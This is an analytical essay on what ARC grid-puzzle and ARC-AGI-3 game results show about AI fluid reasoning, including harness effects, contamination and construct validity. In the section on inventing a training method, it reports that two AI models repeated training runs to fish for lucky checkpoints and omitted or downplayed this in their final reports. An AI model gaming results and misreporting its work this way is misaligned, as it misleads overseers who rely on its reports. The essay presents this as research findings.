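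Perception still limits the models of late 2026. When Kelly and colleagues turned Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort down from high to low, its chance of answering all four easy questions in a group correctly four times each fell from 97.5% to 55.1% in mathematics and symbol manipulation, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% in vision. More reasoning helps little when a model has misread the picture. o3 had shown the same pattern on ConceptARC, where extra effort raised its score on text by nine points but did not raise its score on images unless it could use Python.

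*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) examined 8,573 failures that 24 models made on visual problems and attributed 53% to perception, 41% to missing what a picture implies, and 5% to abstract reasoning. But those problems test intuitive judgements about scenes, so the models had few chances to fail at abstract reasoning.

### Whether a model uses the rule it states

All of this assumes that the stated rule is the one that produced the grid, and there are good reasons to doubt that. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports, in its review of earlier work, that models frequently base an answer on a hint in the prompt without mentioning it in their written reasoning, and that they may keep writing out reasons long after settling on an answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) finds that reasoning models give more faithful accounts than other models,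 but not entirely faithful ones. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes faithfulness as depending on the model, the task and the form of the reasoning.

Beger and colleagues checked whether each rule matched the model's accompanying grid. It did in more than 90% of cases for every model and format, and in 98% for o3 on text, so the rules were rarely unrelated to the answers. But a correct grid for the row 1 4 7 matches both "the middle colour" and "the second-smallest of the rarest", so this check, like the puzzles, can't show which rule the model used. *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (2024), which tested whether models can state simple rules for sorting text, likewise treats a correct statement as necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.

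Wrong grids are better evidence that o3 used the rules it stated. About 61 of its wrong grids on text came with an unintended rule. Since its rules and grids disagreed in only about 2% of all cases, some 50 of these grids must have been the particular wrong answer that the stated rule produces. It would be a strange coincidence if o3 had reached them in some other way. The evidence is weaker for unintended rules that led to correct grids, though it seems reasonable to suppose that o3 worked in much the same way there.

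The rule a model writes for a task can also change from one run to the next. When the researchers ran 48 of the tasks three times, each model's overall rates hardly changed, but its rule fell into the same class all three times in only 54% to 56% of cases. In the later *PotARCin* study, Beger and colleagues compared correct programs that five models had written for a rule with the same models' wrong answers to other questions about it. On the public ARC tasks, the program's output matched the wrong answer only 21% of the time, so most of these mistakes did not come from following the written rule.

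A direct test would be easy to run. After a model states its rule, the experimenter could give it a new grid on which that rule and the intended one lead to different answers, such as one containing the row 4 1 7.

### Reasoning unlike a person

If Claude really did take the second-smallest of the rarest values, it was using fluid reasoning to the extent that the examples guided its search. Nobody had told it to look for that pattern, and finding it means combining known operations to compare frequencies and sizes across several examples, though Claude still missed the idea a person would have had.

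Millière and Rathkopf use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for treating every departure from the human method as a lack of real competence. A network that adds numbers by an algorithm no person uses can still add if the algorithm works for numbers it has not seen, whereas a network that looks up stored sums can't. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) pairs this bias with its opposite, reading human tendencies into a model's output too easily. Beger and colleagues avoid mechanistic chauvinism, since they say explicitly that they don't regard unintended rules as incorrect.

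Their category lumps together rules of very different quality, though. In a task about inside and outside, Gemini's rule was to erase a magenta cell if it touches black background that connects to the edge of the grid. Participants probably didn't put it that way, but the idea is sound, because a region lies outside a closed shape if a path leads from it to the edge. The rule would fail on a solid magenta block three cells thick, whose centre touches no background. A rule about the size of colour numbers is much worse, because swapping two colours can break it. These rules differ in how many new grids they would get right, which has little to do with how human they sound.

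Giving the intended rule doesn't prove that a model reasoned its way to it. ConceptARC has been public since 2023, so a model may have seen some of its tasks in training. The eight language models that Mondorf and colleagues tested solved an average of 54% of the original tasks and 31% of the new ones built on the same concepts. The new tasks may just be harder, particularly those on counting, but memory could explain part of the difference.

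### Newer models

o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all date from the first half of 2025 and are far behind current models. The nearest thing to a repeat is *PotARCin*, which tested models from early 2026 on the 400 public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and on 50 new tasks. It replaces the sentence stating the rule with a program, which the researchers ran on hundreds of further grids for each public task. No one has to judge whether the rule sounds human. The table shows percentages for three of the five models, at low reasoning effort.

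| Model | Public tasks: right grid | Public tasks: right program | New tasks: right grid | New tasks: right program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1 | 79.2 | 45 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6 | 66.8 | 64 | 25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2 | 73.6 | 31 | 14 |

Faulty code explains little of the gap between grids and programs, since about 85% of the failed programs ran but returned a wrong grid. The models evidently solved some test grids without being able to produce a rule that works in general. But each model wrote its program in a separate conversation, so the program may not express the rule the model used to produce its grid.

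The models also had to judge new examples, make one, repair a faulty one, and work back from an output to an input. They passed all five tests on 38% to 58% of the public tasks and on 4% to 8% of the new ones. Requiring five successes instead of one by itself accounts for some of the drop from the single-test scores.

Accuracy has risen a good deal since then. When Lenton and colleagues tried out ARC-like rules for their experiment on learning over time, Claude Opus 5.5 at its highest effort got 450 of 464 answers right, with four grids for each rule. Four grids are a stricter check than one, because an unintended rule that passes a single grid 55% of the time, as o3's did, would pass all four only about 9% of the time if the grids were independent. They are not fully independent, because the same generator makes them all, and the stacked-shapes rule based on bounding boxes would have passed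 every test grid of its puzzle. Even so, a model that is right 97% of the time under these conditions can't be relying on rules as fragile as many of o3's, and the 27% from 2025 can't be used to estimate how often it misses the intended rule.

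## Finding rules by acting in unfamiliar games

A solver working on an ARC grid puzzle gets all its evidence at the start and can't test what the rule would do to another grid. In ARC-AGI-3's games, the solver can make a move and see what changes. It has to experiment this way because nobody tells it what the controls do or what counts as winning.

In cd82, one of the 25 public games, the screen shows a container, some paint and a small target picture at the top left. One key turns the container and another dips it in the paint. The container's direction determines which side takes the colour, so the player wins by turning it the right way before dipping to recreate the picture. Players have to discover all of this, including that the picture is a target.

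The controls in *ARC-AGI-3* are five keys, an undo, and a click on any cell of the grid, and each game uses only some of them. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reactions don't help. Each game has at least six levels. The first is a wordless tutorial, and later levels require players to combine what they learned in earlier ones. Random play wins the first level of the game ls20 about once in 355 attempts. The designers run a random player for a million steps to check that it never wins a level after the first.

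Every move can help a player learn how the game works and get closer to winning. Pressing an unfamiliar key in the game cd82 uses up a move but may reveal what the key does. Players waste moves if they test everything or if they act on the first theory that comes to mind.

### What the moves give away

A model may state a different rule from the one it used to produce its grid, but a player's moves in a game are more closely tied to the theory behind them. A player who believes that clicking a target fills it will click the targets, and when nothing useful happens, an observer can see whether the player gives up the idea or clicks the next target. A finished grid does not show which theories the solver tried and abandoned.

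Each new level also tests the theory the player used to win the previous one. A grid puzzle may never include a case where two possible rules give different results, but a game with six or more levels is likely to, because later levels introduce conditions that the first one lacked.

A single move can still fit several theories, so replays are most informative when the player's reasoning is available alongside the moves. For some models, that reasoning isn't available.

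### Counting moves

The score depends on action efficiency, which means how few moves a solver needs to complete an unfamiliar game, compared with people. For each completed level:

```
level score = (human moves / solver's moves)²
```

If the human figure is 10 moves and a model takes 20, the model earns 25%. If it takes 100, it earns 1%. Official tests stop a model after five times the human number of moves, so the second example, which is the Foundation's own, could not occur in one, and the lowest score for a completed level is about 4%. A model that needs fewer moves than people can earn up to 115% on a level, although the formula as printed would allow 132%.

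Later levels count for more. The second level has twice the weight of the first, the third three times, and so on. In a six-level game the weights add up to 21, so the first level is worth 1/21 of the score and the last 6/21. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so a model that completes the first five levels but fails the sixth gets at most 15/21, or 71%. The overall score is the average across games.

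The score counts only moves made in the game, so it penalises blind search there. A model can think without limit between moves, and once it has worked out the rules, it can test thousands of plans in its reasoning without lowering its score. Counting only moves seems the right choice for a test of learning, since the score then measures how much experience a solver needs.

### What the human figure means

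ARC Prize tested nearly 500 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes 90-minute sessions in which people had one attempt at each game and had not seen it before. They received a fixed fee plus $5 for each game they finished, and nobody mentioned AI to them. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level.

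The human baseline for a level is the median number of moves among the people who completed it. ARC Prize first used the second-best player's count, but found that one lucky choice early in a level could set a standard that skill alone would not reach.

Each level's median excludes the people who got stuck on it, so the baseline describes successful players rather than typical ones. Across the 25 public games, people completed every level of a game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players finished the game r11l, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35. Using the published play logs, OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games, and the private games are harder. ARC Prize's claim that people can solve 100% of the games means that some people solved each game, not that a typical person solves them all.

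### The replays from spring 2026

At the release in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of four leading models on the semi-private games, with 0.50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. If all 55 of those games had six levels, a model could get 0.50% by winning the first level of six games at human speed and no other levels.

The next two models did no better. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. For ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, staff wrote out a winning strategy for each public game and had AI coding agents compare it with the models' reasoning in 160 replays. A person then checked the findings. ARC Prize gives examples of three kinds of failure and calls the first the most common, but it doesn't give counts.

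In that kind of failure, a model noticed what a move did but not how it helped reach the goal. Opus 4.7 knew by its fourth move in the game cd82 that one key turned the container, and by its sixth that another key dipped it. It never combined these facts into a plan to copy the picture, and it scored zero. In another game, cn04, it found how to turn and place shapes correctly at move 23, but then tried to make whole shapes overlap, which was not the goal.

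The models also mistook new games for old ones. In their reasoning, they mentioned Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban, Pong and several others. The game ls20 is about combinations that make up a key, but GPT-5.5 treated it as the brick-breaking game Breakout and spent its moves testing things that only make sense in that game.

The third failure was completing a level with a false theory of its rules. In the game ka59, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 moves while working from the theory that a click teleported its character. That level could be completed despite the error, but the second required matching shapes and pushing them. Opus instead settled on clicking each target to fill it, and never recovered.

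The published scores for ka59 and another game, ar25, allow a comparison that ARC Prize doesn't make. Opus won only the first level of each. Its score of 2.04% on ka59, which has seven levels, implies a human figure of 28 moves for the first level. Opus therefore earned 57% of that level's credit, even though its theory of the game was wrong, as the later levels exposed. In ar25, which has eight levels, Opus correctly saw by its fourth move that movements were mirrored. But its score of 0.15% implies that it still took more than four times as many moves as people on the first level and earned about 5% of the credit. The score on a single level can therefore be a poor guide to whether a model has understood the game.

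### How far the comparison with stuck people goes

Opus in ka59 looks much like Luchins's participants, who kept using the long water-jar method after it had stopped working. Both had just succeeded with a method, which made them less likely to look for another. But the long method did solve the practice problems, whereas Opus had misunderstood the click from the beginning and had succeeded by coincidence.

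Mistaking ls20 for Breakout is more like assuming that the lines in the nine-dot puzzle must stay inside the square. A person might do better if told that ls20 is not Breakout, and an experimenter could give a model the same hint. The replays alone can't show that this mistake caused GPT-5.5 to fail at ls20, since the model might have failed anyway.

Impasse fits the replays less well, because GPT-5.5 had too many ideas rather than too few. In ar25 it correctly named the mirror effect, but then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi instead of acting on what it had found. This is more like the behavior of the models that wrote down the right answer to a riddle and then gave another one. According to ARC Prize, Opus compressed its observations into a confident but wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 had trouble compressing them at all.

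The evidence for that description of GPT-5.5 is weaker. The model did not return its reasoning in the ordinary tests, so the analysts used separate runs in a mode that prompted it to explain itself. Asking the model at every turn what the game might be could itself encourage a string of guesses.

Someone working on the nine dots puzzle also remembers what they were thinking a minute ago, whereas the models may not have had access to their earlier reasoning.

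### Forgetting that looks like failure to learn

A model plays through a harness, the software that controls what it sees, what it remembers and which tools it can use. In July 2026, two OpenAI staff members investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, scored only 7.8% on the semi-private games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to two features of the official harness.

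The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and the short notes it had attached to them, but it had to interpret the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the record could hold no more than about 42 frames. If the same limit applied in the spring, Opus 4.7 could no longer see the first level of ar25 by the time it discovered that game's movable mirror axis at move 227.

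The researchers kept the private reasoning and, instead of deleting old messages, used compaction, in which the model summarises the earlier part of a long record. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. It also completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness.

OpenAI has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the experiment is a good one. The model and the games stayed the same, and the two new settings contain no information about the games. So at least some of the model's apparent inability to learn from experience came from failing to retain it. This also casts doubt on part of the replay analysis, because a model may well go back to considering Tetris if it has no record of having settled on mirrors.

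Forgetting does not explain every failure, since some theories, like the teleporting click, were false from the start. The official harness also carried each full reply forward to the next turn, so a model could have preserved its theory by writing it down. Failing to do so is a real weakness in note-taking, but anyone testing whether a model can find a new rule should try to distinguish it from a failure to find the rule.

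### GPT-6 Astra

In September, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, in two setups. One used ARC Prize's Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, and the other used a "Provider Adapter", which preserves the model's private reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's percentage score on the semi-private games at each level of reasoning effort.

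| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

Six months earlier, no model had reached 1%. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but those scores came from different harnesses. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects this mistake in TNW's earlier coverage and gives the fair comparison as 62.7% against 7.8%. That is still a very large improvement in two months.

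Reasoning effort hardly affected scores with the adapter but affected them greatly with the Standard harness, presumably because a model that loses its earlier reasoning has to repeat it. The gain in the bottom row is harder to explain, because the adapter added more than 60 points with reasoning effort set to none, when there should be little private reasoning to preserve. Some of the benefit may come from keeping a better record of the game itself, but ARC Prize does not test the two features separately.

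At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer moves even after models learned to finish the games, because it thought models would need to explore more. It now finds that once a leading model understands how a game works, the model usually plays about as efficiently as people do. But the 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while the human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted, plus bonuses.

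Astra took notes in a compact notation it made up for each game, recording where objects were, how long a mechanism was, which cell to click for each operation, and what to do next. One note reads "extend 8 to 3; retract 10 to 2; shorten 8 to 1", where 8 and 10 are the colours of two moving parts. In a separate test with a harness that let it run code, Astra wrote a program to find routes through the maze game tu93, then others to handle combat and moving guards as these appeared. Another program compared its predictions with what happened on screen.

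This was missing from the spring replays. Opus 4.7 had noticed what the keys in cd82 did without forming a rule about the game, whereas Astra's notes connect each control to an effect and each effect to a plan. Checking predictions against the screen would also help a player catch a false theory before it led to errors on the next level. A few selected notes don't show how often Astra held a wrong theory. ARC Prize has not published an analysis of Astra's mistakes like the one for the earlier models, though with scores this high there may be few to analyse.

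In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, as TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports. Faisal notes that it used the provider adapter. With the Standard harness it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) gives a higher score, 79%, for Claude Fable 5.2 with the same harness.

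ARC Prize built the Standard harness to compare models from different companies on the same terms, and believes that a future general intelligence should manage with it. The adapter seems fairer for comparing a model with people, because the human testers had no notepad but could remember their earlier thoughts from one move to the next.

### When the harness brings the strategy

Keeping a model's reasoning is different from telling it how to play. At the extreme, the Foundation released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying recorded human moves, to show that a score on those games can mean nothing at all. Most harnesses are somewhere in between. GPT-5.6 Sol has three very different scores on the same 25 public games:

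| Harness | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Official | 13.3 |
| Private reasoning kept, with compaction | 38.3 |
| Schema | 95.35 |

The last figure comes from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues. Their harness, Schema, makes the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan moves. The method applies to any game, but a person came up with it rather than the model. Sol evidently could find the rules when the harness made it work this way, but mostly did not without it. The score is slightly inflated because Zeng and colleagues reran at higher effort any game with a score below 80, and kept the better result.

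The Foundation used an earlier experiment to argue that such harnesses are a poor measure of a model. The Foundation had researchers build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on the other games, which the researchers had not seen. In a variant of the game tr87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. In the game bp35, it scored 0% with and without the harness. The Foundation concludes that a harness's performance on games its builders have seen does not carry over to games they haven't.

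The example doesn't quite support that conclusion, because tr87 was not one of the three games the researchers worked with. The Duke harness still worked on tr87, but it failed on bp35, which only 2 of 14 people finished. The harness let the model search the history of its moves with Python code, so it may have helped partly by serving as memory. It is safer to conclude that the model could read the screen and operate the controls, since it did both in tr87, and that help designed around a few games works on some other games but not at all on the rest.

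The same question arises for the systems in the 2026 competition, which had to run offline on limited hardware. Faisal reports that a team called Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%. Frieder, whose entry scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, had agents test theories with short runs of moves and keep one file of confirmed rules and another of ruled-out hypotheses. The file of ruled-out hypotheses makes up for a weakness seen in the spring, since an agent that has ruled out Breakout need not consider it again. But Frieder, not the agents, decided that they should keep this file. Astra's result with the adapter is better evidence about the model because OpenAI's two settings leave the model to decide how to investigate a game.

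### Whether Astra had practised

Besides using a harness, a developer could bring outside help to a game by training a model on imitations beforehand, as with the grid puzzles. Lukas Donkers, one of the game designers, said in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that AI companies could train on the private games if these ever leaked. Training on imitations would not require a leak, because the 25 public games are free to play and ARC Prize has released hundreds of move-by-move human replays of them.

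In a footnote to *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI says it ran the model with two changed settings and that these changes "do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3". This assurance covers only the harness. OpenAI does not appear to have said whether Astra's training included games made to resemble those in the test. The Foundation wants its official leaderboard to discount systems prepared specially for the games, but it can't inspect what a company trains on.

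Astra used half as many moves as people, possibly because it draws better conclusions from each one. It may also have started with a good idea of which mechanics such games tend to have, and so needed fewer moves to identify them. Part of the difference could come from planning rather than learning, because a careful planner wastes fewer moves than a person does once both know the rules.

Even with practice of this kind, the result would still be informative. The private games are designed to differ from the public ones, and a score near 100% requires winning the late levels, where a theory that worked by luck tends to fail. A model that manages this on dozens of hidden games has very probably worked out most of their rules while playing, at least to the extent of finding which familiar mechanics were present and how they combined. The scores don't establish that it formed new representations.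 In the generally sceptical *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) finds Astra's symbolic models of the games impressive but calls their robustness the key question, and complains that little is known about how the system works. ARC Prize itself points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

Two further checks could narrow down how much Astra knew in advance. The first is to compare its move counts with ARC Prize's estimate of the fewest moves in which someone who already understands a game could win it. A model that came close to that minimum from the first level, in game after game, would be doing almost no exploring, which would be very hard to explain if the mechanics were new to it. The second is to change the rules of a familiar game, as others have done with riddles. Designers could build a game that looks like Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes, but make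 the boxes move only when pulled. A player who relied on the resemblance would keep pushing, and researchers could count those moves in the replay.

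## What a puzzle score supports as a claim about capability

Even if further checks showed that Astra had worked out the rules of its games while playing, that would not by itself show that it reasons well in general. According to Latent Space, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman went further at Astra's launch and said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was here. ARC Prize called the result meaningful progress but declined to call the model AGI.

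The argument from a score to a general ability usually goes like this:

1. The tasks were new to the system.
2. Success required finding the rules.
3. The ability that found the rules is general.
4. So the system has general fluid reasoning.

The first premise needs evidence about what the system practised on, and a private test set provides only some of it. The second needs evidence about the rule behind each answer, because a system can produce the correct grid using the wrong rule. The third needs evidence from tasks other than puzzles, however well supported the first two are.

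Psychologists would treat this as a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 articles from leading AI conferences to see how benchmark designers deal with it. If a benchmark of "intelligence" has high construct validity, a model that does well on it is in some sense intelligent. A score from a benchmark with low validity may be irrelevant or misleading, and according to the review, researchers and policymakers may still rely on it.

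*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains two standard checks that date back to work by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl in 1955. Scores on tests of the same ability should correlate with one another (convergent validity), and they should correlate less with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If ARC measures fluid reasoning, models that do well on it should also do well on other tests of fluid reasoning, and their ARC scores should correlate less with their scores on tests of factual knowledge.

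### Why a person's score predicts more

A person's score on Raven's matrices predicts better than guessing how they will do at arithmetic or insight problems, because mental abilities correlate across individuals. Charles Spearman noticed this pattern early in the twentieth century and attributed it to a general factor, *g*.

The correlation between matrix scores and arithmetic holds among people who acquired their abilities in broadly similar ways, hardly any of whom spent years practising matrices. It would probably not hold for someone who had, since the practice would raise their matrix score and do little for their arithmetic. Developers can easily give a model such practice. After training on one generator's puzzles, Nguyen and Trinh's model became ten times as accurate on them but no better at real ARC tasks.

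*The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) goes further and argues that a general factor in language models would have nothing in common with human *g*, because it would come from correlations in the training data, the models' architecture, their sensitivity to the wording of prompts and the way they split up text. The paper calls this a theorem but lists the four causes without deriving anything from them. Even so, researchers do have to check whether models' scores on different tests correlate, and can't assume it because people's scores do.

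### What correlates among models

Several studies have found a strong general factor in AI models' benchmark scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variation, and every benchmark correlated with it at more than 0.76. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics, coding and science. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also found one general factor, plus some remaining correlations between tests with similar content. It mentions other studies that needed three or more factors.

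These results are only tentative support for the third premise, because the models differ in age and size. Among children aged four to fourteen, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Similarly, a 2026 model may beat a 2023 model at nearly everything because its developers worked on all of those tasks in the years between, and the general factor may reflect that work more than any shared ability. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to compare models of similar size and date, or train one model on ARC-like puzzles and see what else improves.

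A strong general factor also makes discriminant validity hard to show. When nearly all scores rise together, a correlation between ARC and another reasoning test is poor evidence that either one measures reasoning in particular. The factor depends on which tests go into the analysis. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, scores for writing code correlated at only 0.04 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge. Neither MMLU-Pro nor ARC was among the five benchmarks behind the 90% figure.

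The best model in one area isn't necessarily the best in another. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index, with separate versions for mathematics and software. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found a much larger mismatch in 2025. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 99.5% on a well-known mathematics competition, slightly higher than o3. But when both models had to write formal proofs in abstract logic, where mathematical knowledge helps little, o4-mini got 6% right on one set of problems and o3 got 22%.

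Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.0% on ARC-AGI-1, according to Vahdati and colleagues, but 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3. The same organisation runs both tests and describes both as measuring how well a solver adapts to novel tasks. Some of the gap comes from a strict scoring formula and a harness that discarded the model's reasoning. Still, anyone who had taken the 93% as proof of general fluid reasoning would have expected a much higher score on ARC-AGI-3's games.

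### Proofs that nobody could have recalled

The best evidence for the third premise comes from mathematics. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) reports on an AI-made proof about Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics physicists use to describe the forces inside atomic nuclei. Physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checked version in November. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) describes how, the same month, a research system running on an unreleased Anthropic model proved a 2008 conjecture about quantum speedups by its third day.

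Nobody had solved these problems before, so no model could have recalled the answers. That makes them better than ARC's private tasks in one respect, because a developer can't generate a million solved open problems for a model to practise on. A checked proof also rules out a right answer reached by wrong reasoning, since the proof would have failed if the system had misunderstood something essential.

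A computer check doesn't distinguish a proof that depends on a new way of seeing the problem from one that uses known methods in an order nobody had tried. The second kind can be entirely original as a whole, but it belongs to the third of the four grades, combining known rules. Specialists have to read a proof to decide which kind it is, and the 1,147-page written version of the Yang–Mills proof was still unreleased on 12 November.

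The successes also don't show how often the systems fail, since a company has little reason to announce the problems its models couldn't solve. Mathematical ability does not guarantee a good ARC score. GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved open problems when it did badly on the ARC games, though the low score was partly due to the harness.

### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's attempt to measure invention in a field where success is harder to check. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours on AI chips and no internet access. They had to invent a post-training method that beat a strong existing one. Post-training refines a model after it has learned from large amounts of text. The researchers compared the results with a recent technique invented by humans, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither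 model had seen the paper describing that technique.

On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's improvement. But Sol's method slowed training down. When the researchers compared scores after similar amounts of time and excluded gains from repeated runs, the figure fell to 15%, and even that seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

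Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs so that their methods would look better by chance. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but it mentioned them only in passing in its final report. Sol didn't mention its reruns in its report.

Some of Sol's and Fable 5's failure may have come from carrying out experiments badly, which complicates the conclusion that the models can combine known ideas but not find new ones. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had probably read the human paper in training, which makes their attempts something like a puzzle with a rule hint. Astra rebuilt part of the method and got the highest score of any model, while Fable 5.1 tried the method and gave up after several bad results. Neither matched the original, so knowing the idea was evidently not enough.

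The comparison is also demanding, because the researchers chose a technique that had worked well enough to publish, and many human teams with the same budget would presumably fail to match it. The test has included only one technique so far, so the 15% is a poor estimate of how inventive models are in general. But it does count against the claim that a model able to prove new theorems can do original research in any field.

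### Ordinary work and a strategy game

Epoch AI also gave models its own office work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) summarise the October round in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models each attempted 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and planning experiments. The models received a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would. They had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

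The best two, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this is still a failure, because Epoch would reject or revise every one of those pieces if an employee handed it in. One of Astra's mistakes is relevant to fluid reasoning. In a pilot experiment, it set the answer-length limit so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was testing. It had evidence that its setup was faulty but settled on the wrong explanation, much as Opus 4.7 did when it decided that a click teleported its character.

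Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that in the November round, again none of six models met the standard for employees, not even the two at the top of Epoch's index. One of the six, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 that month.

Low scores on office work may partly reflect missing knowledge, such as what Epoch's charts usually look like, so they don't prove poor reasoning. Some of these scores are also rising. Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first try. The Remote Labor Index measures how often a client would accept an AI's work on real freelance projects, and the best rate has risen from 2.5% to 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Better software around the models accounts for some of that increase.

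The strategy game Slay the Spire, in which the player builds a deck of cards, gives a closer comparison with ARC-AGI-3. It is nearly ten years old and models have learned a lot about it in training, so Epoch's researchers also tested them on the sequel, released in 2026. At the hardest setting, Astra won 17% of its games in the original and 35% in the sequel, where that setting is easier. Mantell and Stewart take this as a sign that the models' success doesn't come only from prior knowledge, which seems right. But the best human players win about 85% in the original and 95% in the sequel. So although Astra beats typical people at short unfamiliar games, it isn't an expert at this long one. The gap doesn't show that people learn the game faster, because the best players have had a lot of practice.

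### Three views of what ARC success means

The ARC Prize Foundation's view fits much of this evidence. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the Foundation accepts that reasoning models have some fluid intelligence but holds that they can automate a field only if the underlying model knows enough about it and there is an exact way to check whether an answer is correct. Mathematics meets both conditions unusually well, so the proofs are roughly what the Foundation would predict. The Foundation would also roughly predict the weaker results in graphic design and research planning, where no program can check whether a model's work is good.

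ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, which is far more than winning games with fixed rules. It said at the games' launch, not in response to later scores, that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

The Foundation is less convincing when it says that human reasoning isn't bound by knowledge of a field. Most people failed the radiation problem until someone pointed them to a story they had just memorised, and few could contribute to Yang–Mills theory without years of study. People also reason best about things they know. They seem to differ from models in degree, and nobody has measured how large the difference is now.

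More sceptical researchers suspect that high scores mostly reflect shortcuts. Vahdati and colleagues say they can't tell whether larger models' better ARC scores come from improved reasoning or from contamination and preparation for the test. They found that every type of system did two to three times worse on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1, and took this as a sign of a basic weakness in combining rules. That evidence is now weaker, because ARC-AGI-2 is also much harder for people, who take about ten times as long per task, and systems have since passed 90% on it. The suspicion about preparation is harder to dismiss, because developers still don't disclose what they trained their models on.

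Arkoudas and Batzoglou offer a more careful version of the sceptical view, one that accepts shortcuts based on sound theory. Suppose a solver is asked whether the points of a network can be coloured with two colours so that no two connected points match. If it knows the relevant theorem, it can answer no as soon as it finds a loop with an odd number of points. That is a good solution, but it is little evidence of how the solver would cope without the theorem. On this view, a shortcut can be useful in a working system even if it is a flaw in a test of reasoning.

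A third view is that human reasoning also consists of recombining learned patterns. This view gets some support from Robert Weisberg's account of insight, in which creative solutions grow gradually out of past experience, and from the large overlap that Chuderski and Jastrzębski found between insight and ordinary fluid reasoning. Anyone who holds this view can accept that an AI proof is made of known methods and reply that most human proofs are too.

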